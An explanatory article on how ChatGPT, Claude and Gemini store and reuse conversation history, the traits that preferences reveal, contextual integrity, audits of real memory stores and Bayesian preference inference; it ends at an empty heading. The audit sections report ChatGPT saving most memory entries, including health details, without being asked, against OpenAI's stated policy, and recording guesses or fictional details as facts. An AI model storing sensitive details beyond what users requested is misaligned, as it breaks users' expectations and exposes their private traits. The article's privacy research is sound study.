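# Inferring User Preferences from Conversation History, and the Privacy Risks

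## What an assistant can learn from a chat history

Many AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude keep information from earlier conversations and use it to tailor later answers to the user, which developers call personalisation. For example, someone who once mentioned being vegetarian can ask for a dinner idea and get one without meat. Much of the evidence about what a user wants is in the conversation history, the stored record of what the user and the assistant have said to each other across sessions. This creates a privacy problem because the same record also contains evidence about the user's age, health, religion, income and family, often in messages about something else.

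### How past messages reach the model

A large language model, the program at the core of an assistant, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input is a single sequence of tokens that must fit within a size limit, the context window. The sequence holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the software has added. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. As Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed throughout.

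*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model as a function, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. Nothing passes from one call to the next unless it is in the next prompt. Chat software therefore sends the whole context window again with every turn, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The model can refer to a message from ten minutes ago because that message is still part of its input.

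Each session starts with a new context window. Anthropic's flagship models have windows of up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, but *CALMem* (2026) points out that even a two-million-token window holds nothing from the previous day's session. An assistant without memory therefore starts each session knowing nothing about the particular user, even though it knows a lot about people in general.

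Memory fills the gap. The word here means user-specific information that an assistant keeps outside the model's weights and reads again in later conversations. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday and the model writes a note. On Thursday the software inserts the note into a fresh window, ahead of the user's first message. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, a test of how models handle remembered information, put this as a formula:

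y ∼ M(m · t)

Here m is the memory text for one user, t is the task, the dot joins them end to end, and y is the answer that the model M produces. In this set-up, the model receives all of m with every task, though products differ on this. If m contains a note about a divorce, the model receives it even when the user asks for help with a cover letter, and only the model's handling of the note keeps it out of the letter.

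Lin recommends asking where the product stores information about a person and what policy governs its reuse, rather than whether the model remembers that person. Closing a chat clears the context window but not the provider's logs. The provider may keep those logs and later use them as training data, so information from the conversation could still end up in the model's weights.

### The sick-leave email

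People tend to confuse what a user said, what a system recorded and what someone could conclude. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them with an example. Alice asks an assistant to help with an email asking her manager for sick leave. In the fuller version, she mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can send the client handoff tonight.

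A system with memory might record that Alice "woke up with a fever again" or "asked for help with a sick-leave note to her manager". Each is a memory entry, a single stored statement about a user, and only restates what she wrote.

A reader can also infer things that Alice never stated. She does client work and hands it over herself, which suggests a certain job level. She offers to work while ill, so perhaps her manager expects it. The word "again" hints at a chronic illness, but this inference seems weaker than the others because it rests on a single word that fits the second morning of an ordinary flu just as well. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that draws such conclusions from people's real ChatGPT histories. In their illustration, it assigns 78% confidence to the statement that this user may feel work pressure while sick.

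Monteiro and colleagues describe the process as two hops. The first hop extracts explicit facts, which deployed systems call memories, from messages. The second combines those facts with outside knowledge, in this case about how offices work and how people write to their managers, to produce inferences, which are conclusions about a user that the user did not state. Anyone with the log can check a memory against the message it came from, but no message states that Alice has a chronic illness, and she may be the only person who can say whether it is true. Removing "may have a chronic illness" from her profile achieves little while the fever message remains, since a capable model can draw the same conclusion again.

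Working systems do not always separate what users stated from what they implied. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes an extraction prompt for listing both. The prompt sets a confidence of 0.9 or more for explicit or very clear statements and as little as 0.1 for a "very speculative but plausible" guess. If a system saves this list, some of its memory entries are inferences, and if it drops the scores, the assistant treats guesses as facts in later sessions. Monteiro and colleagues note that some privacy studies also count the extraction of explicit statements as inference. This makes the task easier and the published accuracy figures harder to compare.

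### Why preferences give away traits

A preference is what a user wants from answers or choices, such as short replies, aisle seats or meals without meat, whether the user states it or only shows it by behaviour. A personal attribute is a fact about a person, whether or not it bears on the request. The survey in *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how well people guess what a chatbot can infer about them, covers a typical set of eight: age, place of birth, location, education, income level, occupation, relationship status and sex. Sensitive traits are attributes whose exposure can do particular harm, such as a diagnosis or sexual orientation. European data-protection law has a narrower list, called special-category data, and its own definition of profiling. A user profile is the whole set of memory entries and inferences held about one user.

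These definitions are clear enough on paper, but a single entry can fall under several of them. "Wants recipes without pork" is a preference, and it is also evidence of religion. How strong the evidence is depends on how common the request is among everyone else. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's users are observant Muslims or Jews, that 90% of them at some point ask for recipes without pork, and that 3% of all other users do. Among those who ask, the observant share is then

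(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.38

One harmless-looking entry has raised the estimate from 2% to 38%. The inference would still be wrong more often than right, and a wrong inference does a different kind of harm to someone who simply dislikes pork. A second entry, such as a question about meals before dawn during Ramadan, would raise the estimate much further.

Information about a person's preferences can also reveal an illness, a problem regulators noticed long before chatbots. The FTC (2014), the US consumer-protection agency, studied nine data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about consumers. One of the categories it found was "Diabetes Interest". According to Nextgov's *FTC Lifts the Veil on Companies That Sell Your Data* (2014), a person in this category could receive advertisements for sugar-free products, but an insurance company could also use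 the label to classify that person as high-risk.

Some preferences, such as a liking for short answers, reveal very little about a person and would be of almost no use to an insurer. But the preferences that help an assistant most, about food, money, travel or how to break bad news, are useful because they follow from something about the person's life, so they are also evidence of it. A filter that deletes "health" and "religion" but keeps "preferences" has no good way to handle a request for recipes without pork, which is a preference that may also reveal the user's religion.

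### Contextual integrity

If a record's content does not settle whether it is harmful, the setting it came from may. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of that setting. She began with shopper cards, closed-circuit cameras and other surveillance in public, for which older accounts of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers. The 2004 article describes two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern what people reveal in a setting. For example, a patient tells a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Norms of distribution govern where the information may go afterwards.

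*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) sets out the version of contextual integrity that most computer scientists now use. It has five parameters: the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition of transfer, such as consent, confidentiality or sale. When Alice emails her manager that she has a fever, she is both sender and subject, the manager is the recipient, the information concerns health, and the manager receives it in confidence in order to approve her leave. Sending the same information to Alice's client would be a breach. It would also be a breach if the manager sold it, even though the type of information would be the same.

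Nissenbaum objects to trading privacy against usefulness, because doing so assumes that privacy means stopping the flow of information. Mireshghallah and colleagues build this objection into their test by marking the same attribute as necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. A model that revealed nothing would commit no violations, but it would also withhold information that some tasks need.

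Nissenbaum also rejects the reasoning, common among companies, that they may infer whatever they can from data they obtained legitimately. In the best-known case, the US retailer Target analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. In her view, the norms that apply to information about a pregnancy still apply when it is inferred from purchases of toiletries and vitamins. If anything, she suggests, those stricter norms should also apply to the shopping list. By the same reasoning, a conclusion about Alice's chronic illness deserves the protection of medical information even though it was inferred from an office email.

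The theory fits assistants less well in two respects. First, it depends on identifying a setting. Nissenbaum treats a breach of existing norms as only a first verdict, then weighs the interests at stake, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. But a general-purpose assistant acts as typist, medical adviser and confidant in one chat window and has few settled norms of its own, so two careful people could classify the same message differently. Second, none of the theory's five parameters covers how information is used. The provider receives the same message from Alice whether it then improves her draft or selects an advertisement for her. Nissenbaum says that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter for use, and that she is increasingly persuaded.

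### Who can draw the inferences

The answer to "who learns this?" differs with the text that each party holds. Four parties matter:

- The assistant works from whatever is in its context window at that moment, including any memory entries that the software has inserted. Its conclusions may show only in the tone or content of a reply.
- The provider, the company that runs the assistant, can hold the full log. It can run any model over the log at any later time, for purposes that have nothing to do with the original request.
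- A recipient of the assistant's output sees only what the output contains. Alice's manager is one. A client who gets an email that the assistant drafted next month is another, and so is an outside application that the assistant calls on her behalf.
- An outsider may obtain the log itself. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, point out that such logs now reach researchers and public datasets, and that companies retain them under court order and prepare them for advertising.

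In an attribute inference attack, someone uses a model to deduce personal attributes from text that does not state them. An assistant uses the same technique to personalise an answer.

### Profiles before chatbots

Search engines and advertisers have built profiles of people for more than two decades, using queries, clicks, purchases and tracking cookies. The data brokers in the FTC's study sorted people into groups such as "dog owner", "expectant parent" and "cholesterol focus", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *FTC calls for curbs on consumer data collection* (2014). So inferring people's health from their behaviour and selling the results are not new practices.

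People often tell an assistant why they want something. A search for sugar-free biscuits doesn't show the reason for it, but a person asking an assistant about them is likely to explain that their doctor has warned them about blood sugar, that a parent had diabetes, or that their budget is tight this month. Zaman and Garimella collected complete ChatGPT histories from more than a thousand volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They had a language model classify 1.24 million of the messages and found personal information in 34.5%. Few of the flagged messages were outright declarations. Only 1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender, while 25.1% contained information about work or education and 11.6% about mood, personality or state of mind. In another set of real conversations, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in 35% of conversations overall, in 51% of those about health,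 and in more than half of those about mental health.

An assistant can learn a lot about a user from a single conversation. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine attributes from each of 240 conversations, or 43% of the attributes it could have found. The conversations were synthetic, so this result depends on how freely the simulated patients talked.

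The one direct comparison does not support the claim that chat logs reveal more than any earlier kind of data. Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of their Indian volunteers. They gave each history separately to the same openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B, and asked it to infer six attributes. The scores below are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

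| Attribute | ChatGPT history | Google searches | YouTube searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

ChatGPT histories predicted age, education and voting better than searches did, while searches were better for religion and income. The gender result means little, since 174 of the 212 people were men and a model that always guessed "male" would score well. Most of the other differences are a few points in a small sample. The researchers also removed explicit self-descriptions from the ChatGPT histories, although people describe themselves more in conversation than in searches. A stronger model might infer more from any of the sources. The pattern is still plausible, because a single search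 for a prayer time or a loan can reveal a lot about religion or income, while education shows in how someone writes over many months. A company that runs both a search engine and an assistant can hold both kinds of record about the same person.

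## How deployed assistants store and reuse past conversations

After a year or two of regular use, a person's conversation history can be far too long to fit in a prompt, so companies condense it, search it, or do both. Each method fails in different ways. ChatGPT's oldest method, a list of saved facts, is the easiest to follow.

### From a remark to a later answer

Suppose a user writes "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", an example from *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system. In the original system, the model handles such a message while composing its reply, when it can also call tools, which are programs for jobs such as running code or generating images. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of real memory stores, explains that a tool named bio adds, changes and deletes memory entries. The word "remember"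 is a strong cue to call bio. The model writes a short note in its own words, perhaps "User is travelling to Singapore in July", and sends it to the tool, which saves it as a memory entry and returns a confirmation.

The fact is now in both the chat and the list. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, ChatGPT stores the two separately, so deleting one does not delete the other.

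The software can add the entry to the context window in later chats. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has a few free days after a work trip to Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT proposes a general tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and the food stalls. With memory, it plans a day at the wildlife parks, keeps the user out of the midday heat, and prioritizes restaurants that take reservations because this user dislikes cramped solo seating. Memory can also affect steps before the reply, such as when ChatGPT uses a remembered location or diet to word a web search.

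The saved entry remains after the trip ends. In another of OpenAI's illustrations, a user who is back in California asks for takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT lists 24-hour restaurants in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning. The entry was accurate when the model wrote it, but nothing prompted the system to check it again. Revision is the step that a plain list handles worst.

### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

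OpenAI began testing saved memories in ChatGPT in February 2024, launched them that April and had extended them to free users by September. According to the original announcement, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". In one example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a birthday card design with a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI now compares using this first version to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

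In April 2025 OpenAI added a second source, which the settings call "chat history". A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, reads many past conversations and summarizes what seems useful. It ran alongside the saved list and did not need a cue like "remember". A passing remark too minor to be saved from its own chat can still enter the summary, particularly if the user makes similar remarks in other chats. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details from chat history can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as helpful.

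In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that he first assumed ChatGPT searched old chats when it needed them. An investigation by Johann Rehberger suggested instead that the software inserts a detailed summary of them at the start of every new chat. Willison used a prompt that makes ChatGPT print the summary and got four sections, covering his response preferences, past topics, "helpful user insights" and metadata about his use of the product.

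Much of the summary went beyond anything he had asked ChatGPT to remember. It placed him in Half Moon Bay, California, and described him as an avid birdwatcher with a fondness for pelicans. It also described habits, such as cross-checking information and asking for recalculations. The metadata included his device, the age of his account (237 weeks), his average message length, and a rating of "good interaction quality" for 30 of his last 121 messages. A model can make mistakes when it reproduces its own prompt, so the printout may not be exact, but details such as the app version and account age are unlikely to be made up. They also show that a user profile can combine what a person wrote with what the provider measured.

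The summary was included in every chat, so it affected unrelated tasks. Willison uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The image included a large "Half Moon Bay" sign, and ChatGPT said this was partly because he had mentioned the town before. He had been content with the saved list because he could read every note and delete the unhelpful ones.

Dreaming V3, which OpenAI released in June 2026, bases the whole system on background synthesis. OpenAI concedes that the 2025 version was never good enough to work without the saved list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of the older system's bullet points. The process also revises what it has written, so that after the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to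 Singapore in July 2026", and a request for takeaway brings up restaurants near home.

OpenAI tests whether a model carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current as time passes. In the first test, answering a question requires a fact about the user, such as which camera "my underwater photography setup" refers to, and the model scores well if it uses the fact correctly. The preference test checks, among other things, that a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. The third test uses questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. OpenAI reports improvement on all three, but these are the company's own tests, and they mostly reward using what the system remembers. An instruction such as "don't bring up Stan again" counts as a preference, but OpenAI describes no test of whether the model leaves out details that a user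 would not want used in a task but never thought to forbid.

Users can read a condensed version of the profile on a memory summary page, where they can correct it, add to it, or tell ChatGPT which topics to raise and when. OpenAI warns that the page may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and that the list of sources under a personalised answer may also be incomplete. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete the source. To remove the fact, the user has to find every place that holds it, which can include the summary, the saved list, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. With the 2024 list, users had two places to check. They can switch back to that list where OpenAI offers the option.

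The compute needed for synthesised profiles had limited who got them. Adding to a saved list takes one short note, while dreaming has a model process many conversations for each user in the background. From June 2025, free users had only a lightweight version with short-term continuity. OpenAI says it has since cut the compute needed to serve dreaming to free users by roughly a factor of five, which let it start extending the new system to them. The reduction improves the answers that free users get and lets OpenAI maintain a continually updated profile of far more people.

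### Searching old chats and separating projects

An assistant can also leave old conversations as they are and search them on demand. Claude does this on paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. If a user asks what they decided about hotels in Singapore, the search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and the answer links to the original chats.

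An assistant that searches past conversations has no standing summary that can become outdated, and old material stays out of a conversation until the model searches for it. But the model can miss relevant facts. If a vegetarian asks for a dinner idea without mentioning their diet, nothing in the request points to the earlier chat where they did. A search can also return the user's original wording, along with whatever else they wrote around the fact.

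Claude also has a memory, and its design has moved in almost the opposite direction from ChatGPT's. The older version, which a small number of organisations still use, rebuilt a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. The current one saves individual topics during the conversation, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take that into account in the next chat. Deleting a conversation in the older version removed it from the next summary, but in the current one the user has to delete saved entries separately from the chat they came from, as with ChatGPT's saved list.

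Both companies also let users limit memory to a project, a folder of related chats with its own instructions and files. Willison asked for this in May 2025 so that role-play in one chat would not affect his others, and OpenAI released it that August. With project-only memory, chats inside and outside a ChatGPT project cannot refer to each other. Claude gives each project its own memory, separate from other projects. By default, though, project chats also use memory from the user's ordinary chats, and ordinary chats can use what Claude saved in the project. Users can prevent this sharing by turning off "Use account memory" for that project.

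Of the features in these products, projects most closely resemble the social settings that contextual integrity relies on. A user who keeps medical questions in one project and job applications in another has roughly indicated which information belongs where. But users have to do this sorting themselves, before the conversation starts.

### Defaults and sources in late 2026

Google's Gemini draws on the widest range of records, because Google also runs its users' email, photo storage and video history. Gemini uses past chats by default. In February, 9to5Google (2026) reported that this feature was reaching free users everywhere except Europe, where Google planned to add it later. Personal Intelligence, now Google's name for all of Gemini's personalisation, can also use Gmail, Photos, YouTube history and other services. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*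 explains that this wider feature stays off until the user enables it. It then applies to each new chat by default, although Google is gradually adding a switch to turn it off for a single conversation. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes how users can also type in facts for Gemini to keep, or ask it to remember something during a chat.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
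|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Varies by plan and region; the 2026 system starts off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | On for individual plans; on for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026, off in older ones | Past chats on; connected apps off until the user enables them |
| Sources | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail | Chats, and tasks that the user gives to Cowork in the cloud | Past chats, the user's instructions, connected services such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube |
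| What the user can inspect | A summary of the profile, or a list of saved memories in the older system | A list of topics, each of which the user can open, edit or delete | Past chats, instructions and a list of connected apps |
| Narrower scope | Project-only memory; temporary chats without personalisation | Project memory; single chats without memory; incognito chats | A switch for each chat, which Google is still introducing |

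Cowork, in the table, is Anthropic's product for handing longer tasks to Claude. Once Claude has used a person's linked financial accounts in a chat, it is designed not to save anything from that chat to memory or search the chat later. OpenAI has a comparable restriction for patient data. Its contract for handling such data under US health law does not cover the 2026 memory system, and OpenAI tells healthcare customers not to enter patient data when they use the feature.

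Users can also move a profile between companies. Anthropic offers an experimental way to import memories from other assistants and export Claude's, and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to upload exported chats in files of up to five gigabytes each. Uploading chats saves users from starting again, but it also gives the new provider raw conversations from before they became its customers, which permit many more inferences than a short list of preferences.

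### What an audit found in real stores

Company help pages give little idea of what assistants store over months of ordinary use. Dash and colleagues examined the ChatGPT data of 80 people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants requested copies of their data under the GDPR and donated them. The researchers searched for the confirmation message that bio returns and traced each one back to the user's message before it. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people.

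In 84 cases, or 4%, the user's message contained wording such as "remember", "note that", "save" or "forget". The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted. Keyword matching misses requests such as "from now on, call me Sam", and the published keywords are English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. It can also count "save this as a table" as a request about memory. But even if the search had missed four requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have written about 80% of the entries unprompted.

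A larger, less formal analysis, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found a similar pattern. Of 12,112 entries from 766 users in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere, only 0.6% showed signs of an explicit request. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass and says that GPT-5's labels may contain errors.

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label each entry using the GDPR's definitions. It classified 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, most often about health. But 91% of the people with entries had at least one containing personal data, and 54% had at least one containing special-category data.

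These labels are not very reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 entries by hand, and GPT-4o agreed with them 74% of the time on average, while they agreed with each other 88% of the time. Even a high agreement rate would prove little for a rare category. If 7% of entries contain special-category data, a labeller that never found any would still be right 93% of the time. The GDPR also applies to more entries than the 28%, because it covers any information relating to an identifiable person. That includes "prefers concise replies" when it is stored in someone's account.

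The researchers also found that 52% of entries contained psychological information, using categories from research on how people understand other minds, including beliefs, emotions, intentions and desires. GPT-4o's labels for this information matched the human ones 93% of the time. Of the psychological entries, 73% contained desires, which included preferences and goals. This makes the 52% figure less alarming, since the purpose of the feature is to record what users want. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. Few people would expect to find some of these notes in a settings menu, such as one recording that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

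### How faithful the entries are

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what the user said. This figure is the average share of an entry's words that appear anywhere in the user's full history of messages and earlier memories. The average falls to 63% for the user's messages in the same conversation and to 47% for the message that triggered the entry. A long history contains most common words, so some of the overlap would occur by chance. The full comparison also counts earlier memories as evidence, so one mistaken entry could appear to support the next.

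A separate, more informative check used GPT-4o to rate whether each entry followed from the full history. Its ratings closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 50. It classified 77% of entries as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may be accurate, because GPT-4o did not have access to files that users had uploaded, such as a CV with the person's name on it.

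The errors tend to be memories that go slightly beyond what the user said. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true, though the person had not said it. Another user asked ChatGPT to give someone a more interesting occupation than travel writer, apparently for a piece of fiction, and ChatGPT saved the new job as a fact about that person. Because such an entry keeps none of the surrounding conversation, a model that reads it months later cannot tell that the job was invented.

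Garimella's larger set shows a different weakness, which is that some entries were accurate but did not need to be kept. About 65% of the entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But one held a student's database username and password, copied from a homework question, and others listed medications with exact doses. Some 5.8% identified people other than the user, such as children, former partners and colleagues. More than a quarter of users had at least one such entry, about someone who had never used the feature and probably did not know the entry existed.

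Both analyses cover individual memory entries, the oldest part of the system. Dash and colleagues collected their data before Dreaming V3 appeared, and they could not have seen the background summary that Willison printed by looking at bio's messages. For a tool that rewords messages to reveal less, they also had openly available models imitate ChatGPT's extraction and ran them on users' messages generally, including many from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, depending on the method. The imitation only approximates ChatGPT's behaviour, but the modest rise suggests that a process that reads everything would mainly collect more entries, with a slightly larger share of them sensitive.

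### Health details and OpenAI's stated policy

When OpenAI announced memory in 2024, it said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT falls short of this policy in practice. They do not report how many special-category entries followed a user's request, but their totals give a lower limit on how many did not. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (seven per cent) were special-category. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned special-category topics, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 of these entries without a request. This estimate depends on the keyword search and GPT-4o's labels, so it could be well off, but only large errors in the same direction would bring it to zero.

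OpenAI's statements about whether ChatGPT remembers sensitive information are no longer consistent. In September 2026, OpenAI still told users on a help page about its yearly recap feature that it trains ChatGPT not to proactively remember such information. *Memory in ChatGPT*, from October 2026, warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it". Both statements can be true, because training makes a behaviour less likely without ruling it out. But someone who reads only the recap page will expect more protection than the audits support.

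Stricter filtering would make assistants less helpful to some users. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a traveller, Wadsworth Kaplan, who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

By default, Anthropic's Claude does not store topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity, but users can allow it to. The first time Claude declines to save a sensitive topic, it shows a notice with the option to allow them. If the user accepts, Claude shows another notice each time it saves one. It does not store government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. The default still requires Claude to recognise sensitive topics, which is hard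 when an entry only implies one, as a request for recipes without pork may imply a religion.

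## How preferences are inferred from a few conversations

A user who asked for recipes without pork may never eat pork, or may have been cooking for a friend. An assistant that uses the saved request later has to guess what the user wants now, usually from little evidence, and then choose an answer that will still be acceptable if the guess is wrong.

### The problem as a formula

Let H be the conversation history, θ (theta) the user's preference, which the assistant cannot observe, and a a possible answer. V(a, θ) is how good that answer is for someone with preference θ. The best answer, a*, is the one with the highest expected value:

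a* = argmaxₐ Σ_θ P(θ | H) · V(a, θ)

P(θ | H) is the probability of a preference θ given the conversation history H. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(H | θ) · P(θ). The prior, P(θ), is the probability of the preference before the assistant has read anything, based on how common it is. The likelihood, P(H | θ), is how probable these messages would be from someone with that preference.

An assistant's language model normally reads the history, or notes made from it, and writes an answer without calculating any of this. The formula is still a useful standard because it shows what a given method leaves out.

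The history is usually weak evidence about θ. Most people use chatbots as tools and reveal what they like only in passing, such as when they ask for help polishing an email that mentions where they eat. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2025) simulates conversations built around hints of this kind for 1,000 invented users. Messages also reflect the task at hand, so someone who asks for an explanation that a ten-year-old could follow may be a physicist preparing a school visit. Preferences also change. A user who once wanted vegetarian recipes may ask for high-protein meals after starting a fitness routine.

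Models handle messages about other people badly. Jiang and colleagues tested several OpenAI models on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models were 42% accurate on the user's own preferences, but only 17.5% accurate when they had to tell someone else's preference from the user's.

People are inconsistent even when they choose directly between two answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. If each choice independently matches a settled preference with a fixed probability, that probability is about 80%. On this rough estimate, even a perfect model of these people's preferences would mispredict about one choice in five.

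### Pork, alcohol and a dinner guest

Suppose that 10% of users avoid pork and alcohol. All the numbers in this example are invented. One user asks for a stew without pork, which someone with the preference would do with probability 0.5 and anyone else with probability 0.05. Later the same user asks what could replace the wine in a sauce, for which the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. If the two requests are independent given the preference, the posterior probability that this user avoids pork and alcohol is

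(0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.0200 / 0.0245 ≈ 0.82

The stew alone raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.53, and the sauce does the rest.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If only 1% of users have the preference, the same two messages raise its probability to 0.29. If a system starts from 0.30 because of the user's name or home town, those messages raise it to 0.94. Relying on a stereotype in this way is an error that is hard to notice because it often produces the right answer, but it fails people who differ from what others expect of their group. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, models were right about 49% of the time when a preference fitted a stereotype of the user and 33% when it went against one.

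The possibility of a guest affects the estimate more. If the user was cooking both dishes for someone else, the requests are equally likely whatever the user eats, so they provide no evidence about the user's diet and the estimate returns to 0.10. If the assistant thinks there is an even chance that both dishes were for a guest, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.46. The independence assumption may also be wrong. Two requests about one dinner can have a single cause, and multiplying their likelihoods counts that cause twice.

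The assistant still has to suggest a dish. Suppose a pork and wine stew is worth 10 points to most people and nothing to someone who avoids both, while a chicken dish is worth 8 to everyone. If p is the probability that the user avoids both, the stew has an expected value of 10(1 − p), so chicken is the better suggestion whenever p is above 0.2, as it is at 0.82, 0.46 and 0.29. The assistant can therefore serve this user well without deciding whether they avoid pork and alcohol. But if it saves only "avoids pork and alcohol" to memory, it leaves out the 18% chance of error.

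### From a wish to a preference to a value

A passing wish is what someone wants from one answer, such as no pork tonight. A stable preference recurs on other occasions. A value is a reason behind the preference, such as religious observance or concern for animals. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* counts only stable, long-term and context-independent statements as user attributes, which excludes much of what people type.

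A system can infer a stable preference from repeated requests if the user makes them on separate occasions and is choosing for themselves. Five pork-free requests made while planning one menu are only slightly better evidence than one, since they may all have the same temporary cause, such as a guest or a week-long diet. Requests in March, June and October are much stronger evidence because such a cause would have to recur each time. A plain statement such as "I don't eat pork" can replace repetition, unless the user is writing it for a character in a story or in an email on someone else's behalf.

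Repeated requests alone do not justify inferring a value from a preference. An observant Muslim, a patient following a doctor's advice and someone who dislikes the taste could all send the same pork-free requests. If the requests are equally likely under each reason, fifty more of them do not change the reasons' relative probabilities. The assistant needs evidence that is more likely under one reason than another, such as a question about halal butchers or the user's own explanation.

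A system rarely needs to know the value behind a food preference to suggest dinner. The value becomes useful when the system tries to generalise, for example from food to interest-free loans. A wrong guess about a value therefore affects many more answers than a wrong guess about a recipe, and in this case it is also a guess about the user's religion.

### Extracting attributes with a prompt

The simplest method is to give a language model the conversation history and ask it to list the user's attributes. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* split long histories into chunks of up to 50,000 tokens and had Llama 3.3 70B list the attributes that each chunk stated or implied, with its reasoning and a confidence score. It then discarded attributes scored below 0.4 and merged those that overlapped. The method requires no training and can infer attributes from a single message, although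 the study required at least three conversations and 15 turns for real users.

The model generates the confidence scores itself, and nothing in the method ensures that they match how often it is right. Three annotators judged 1,983 attributes from real and simulated users that had passed the cut-off. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 cases that they had marked uncertain. It classed 54% as over-generalisation, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In 20%, the visible conversation did not support the attribute. In 16%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as inferring five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter.

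These percentages are rough because the annotators were judging strangers and their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the most common mistake is treating a passing wish as a stable preference. A higher cut-off would not necessarily remove this mistake, because a model can assign high confidence to an over-generalisation.

As a second check, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the human judgements. It caught 93% of the problematic attributes, though about four in ten of its warnings were false alarms. When they sent the flagged attributes back to the extraction model for revision, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a trial with 250 attributes. Some of that gain may come from revising attributes into weaker statements. For example, "once asked for a French translation" is much easier to accept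 than "is learning French", but also much less useful.

### General user models

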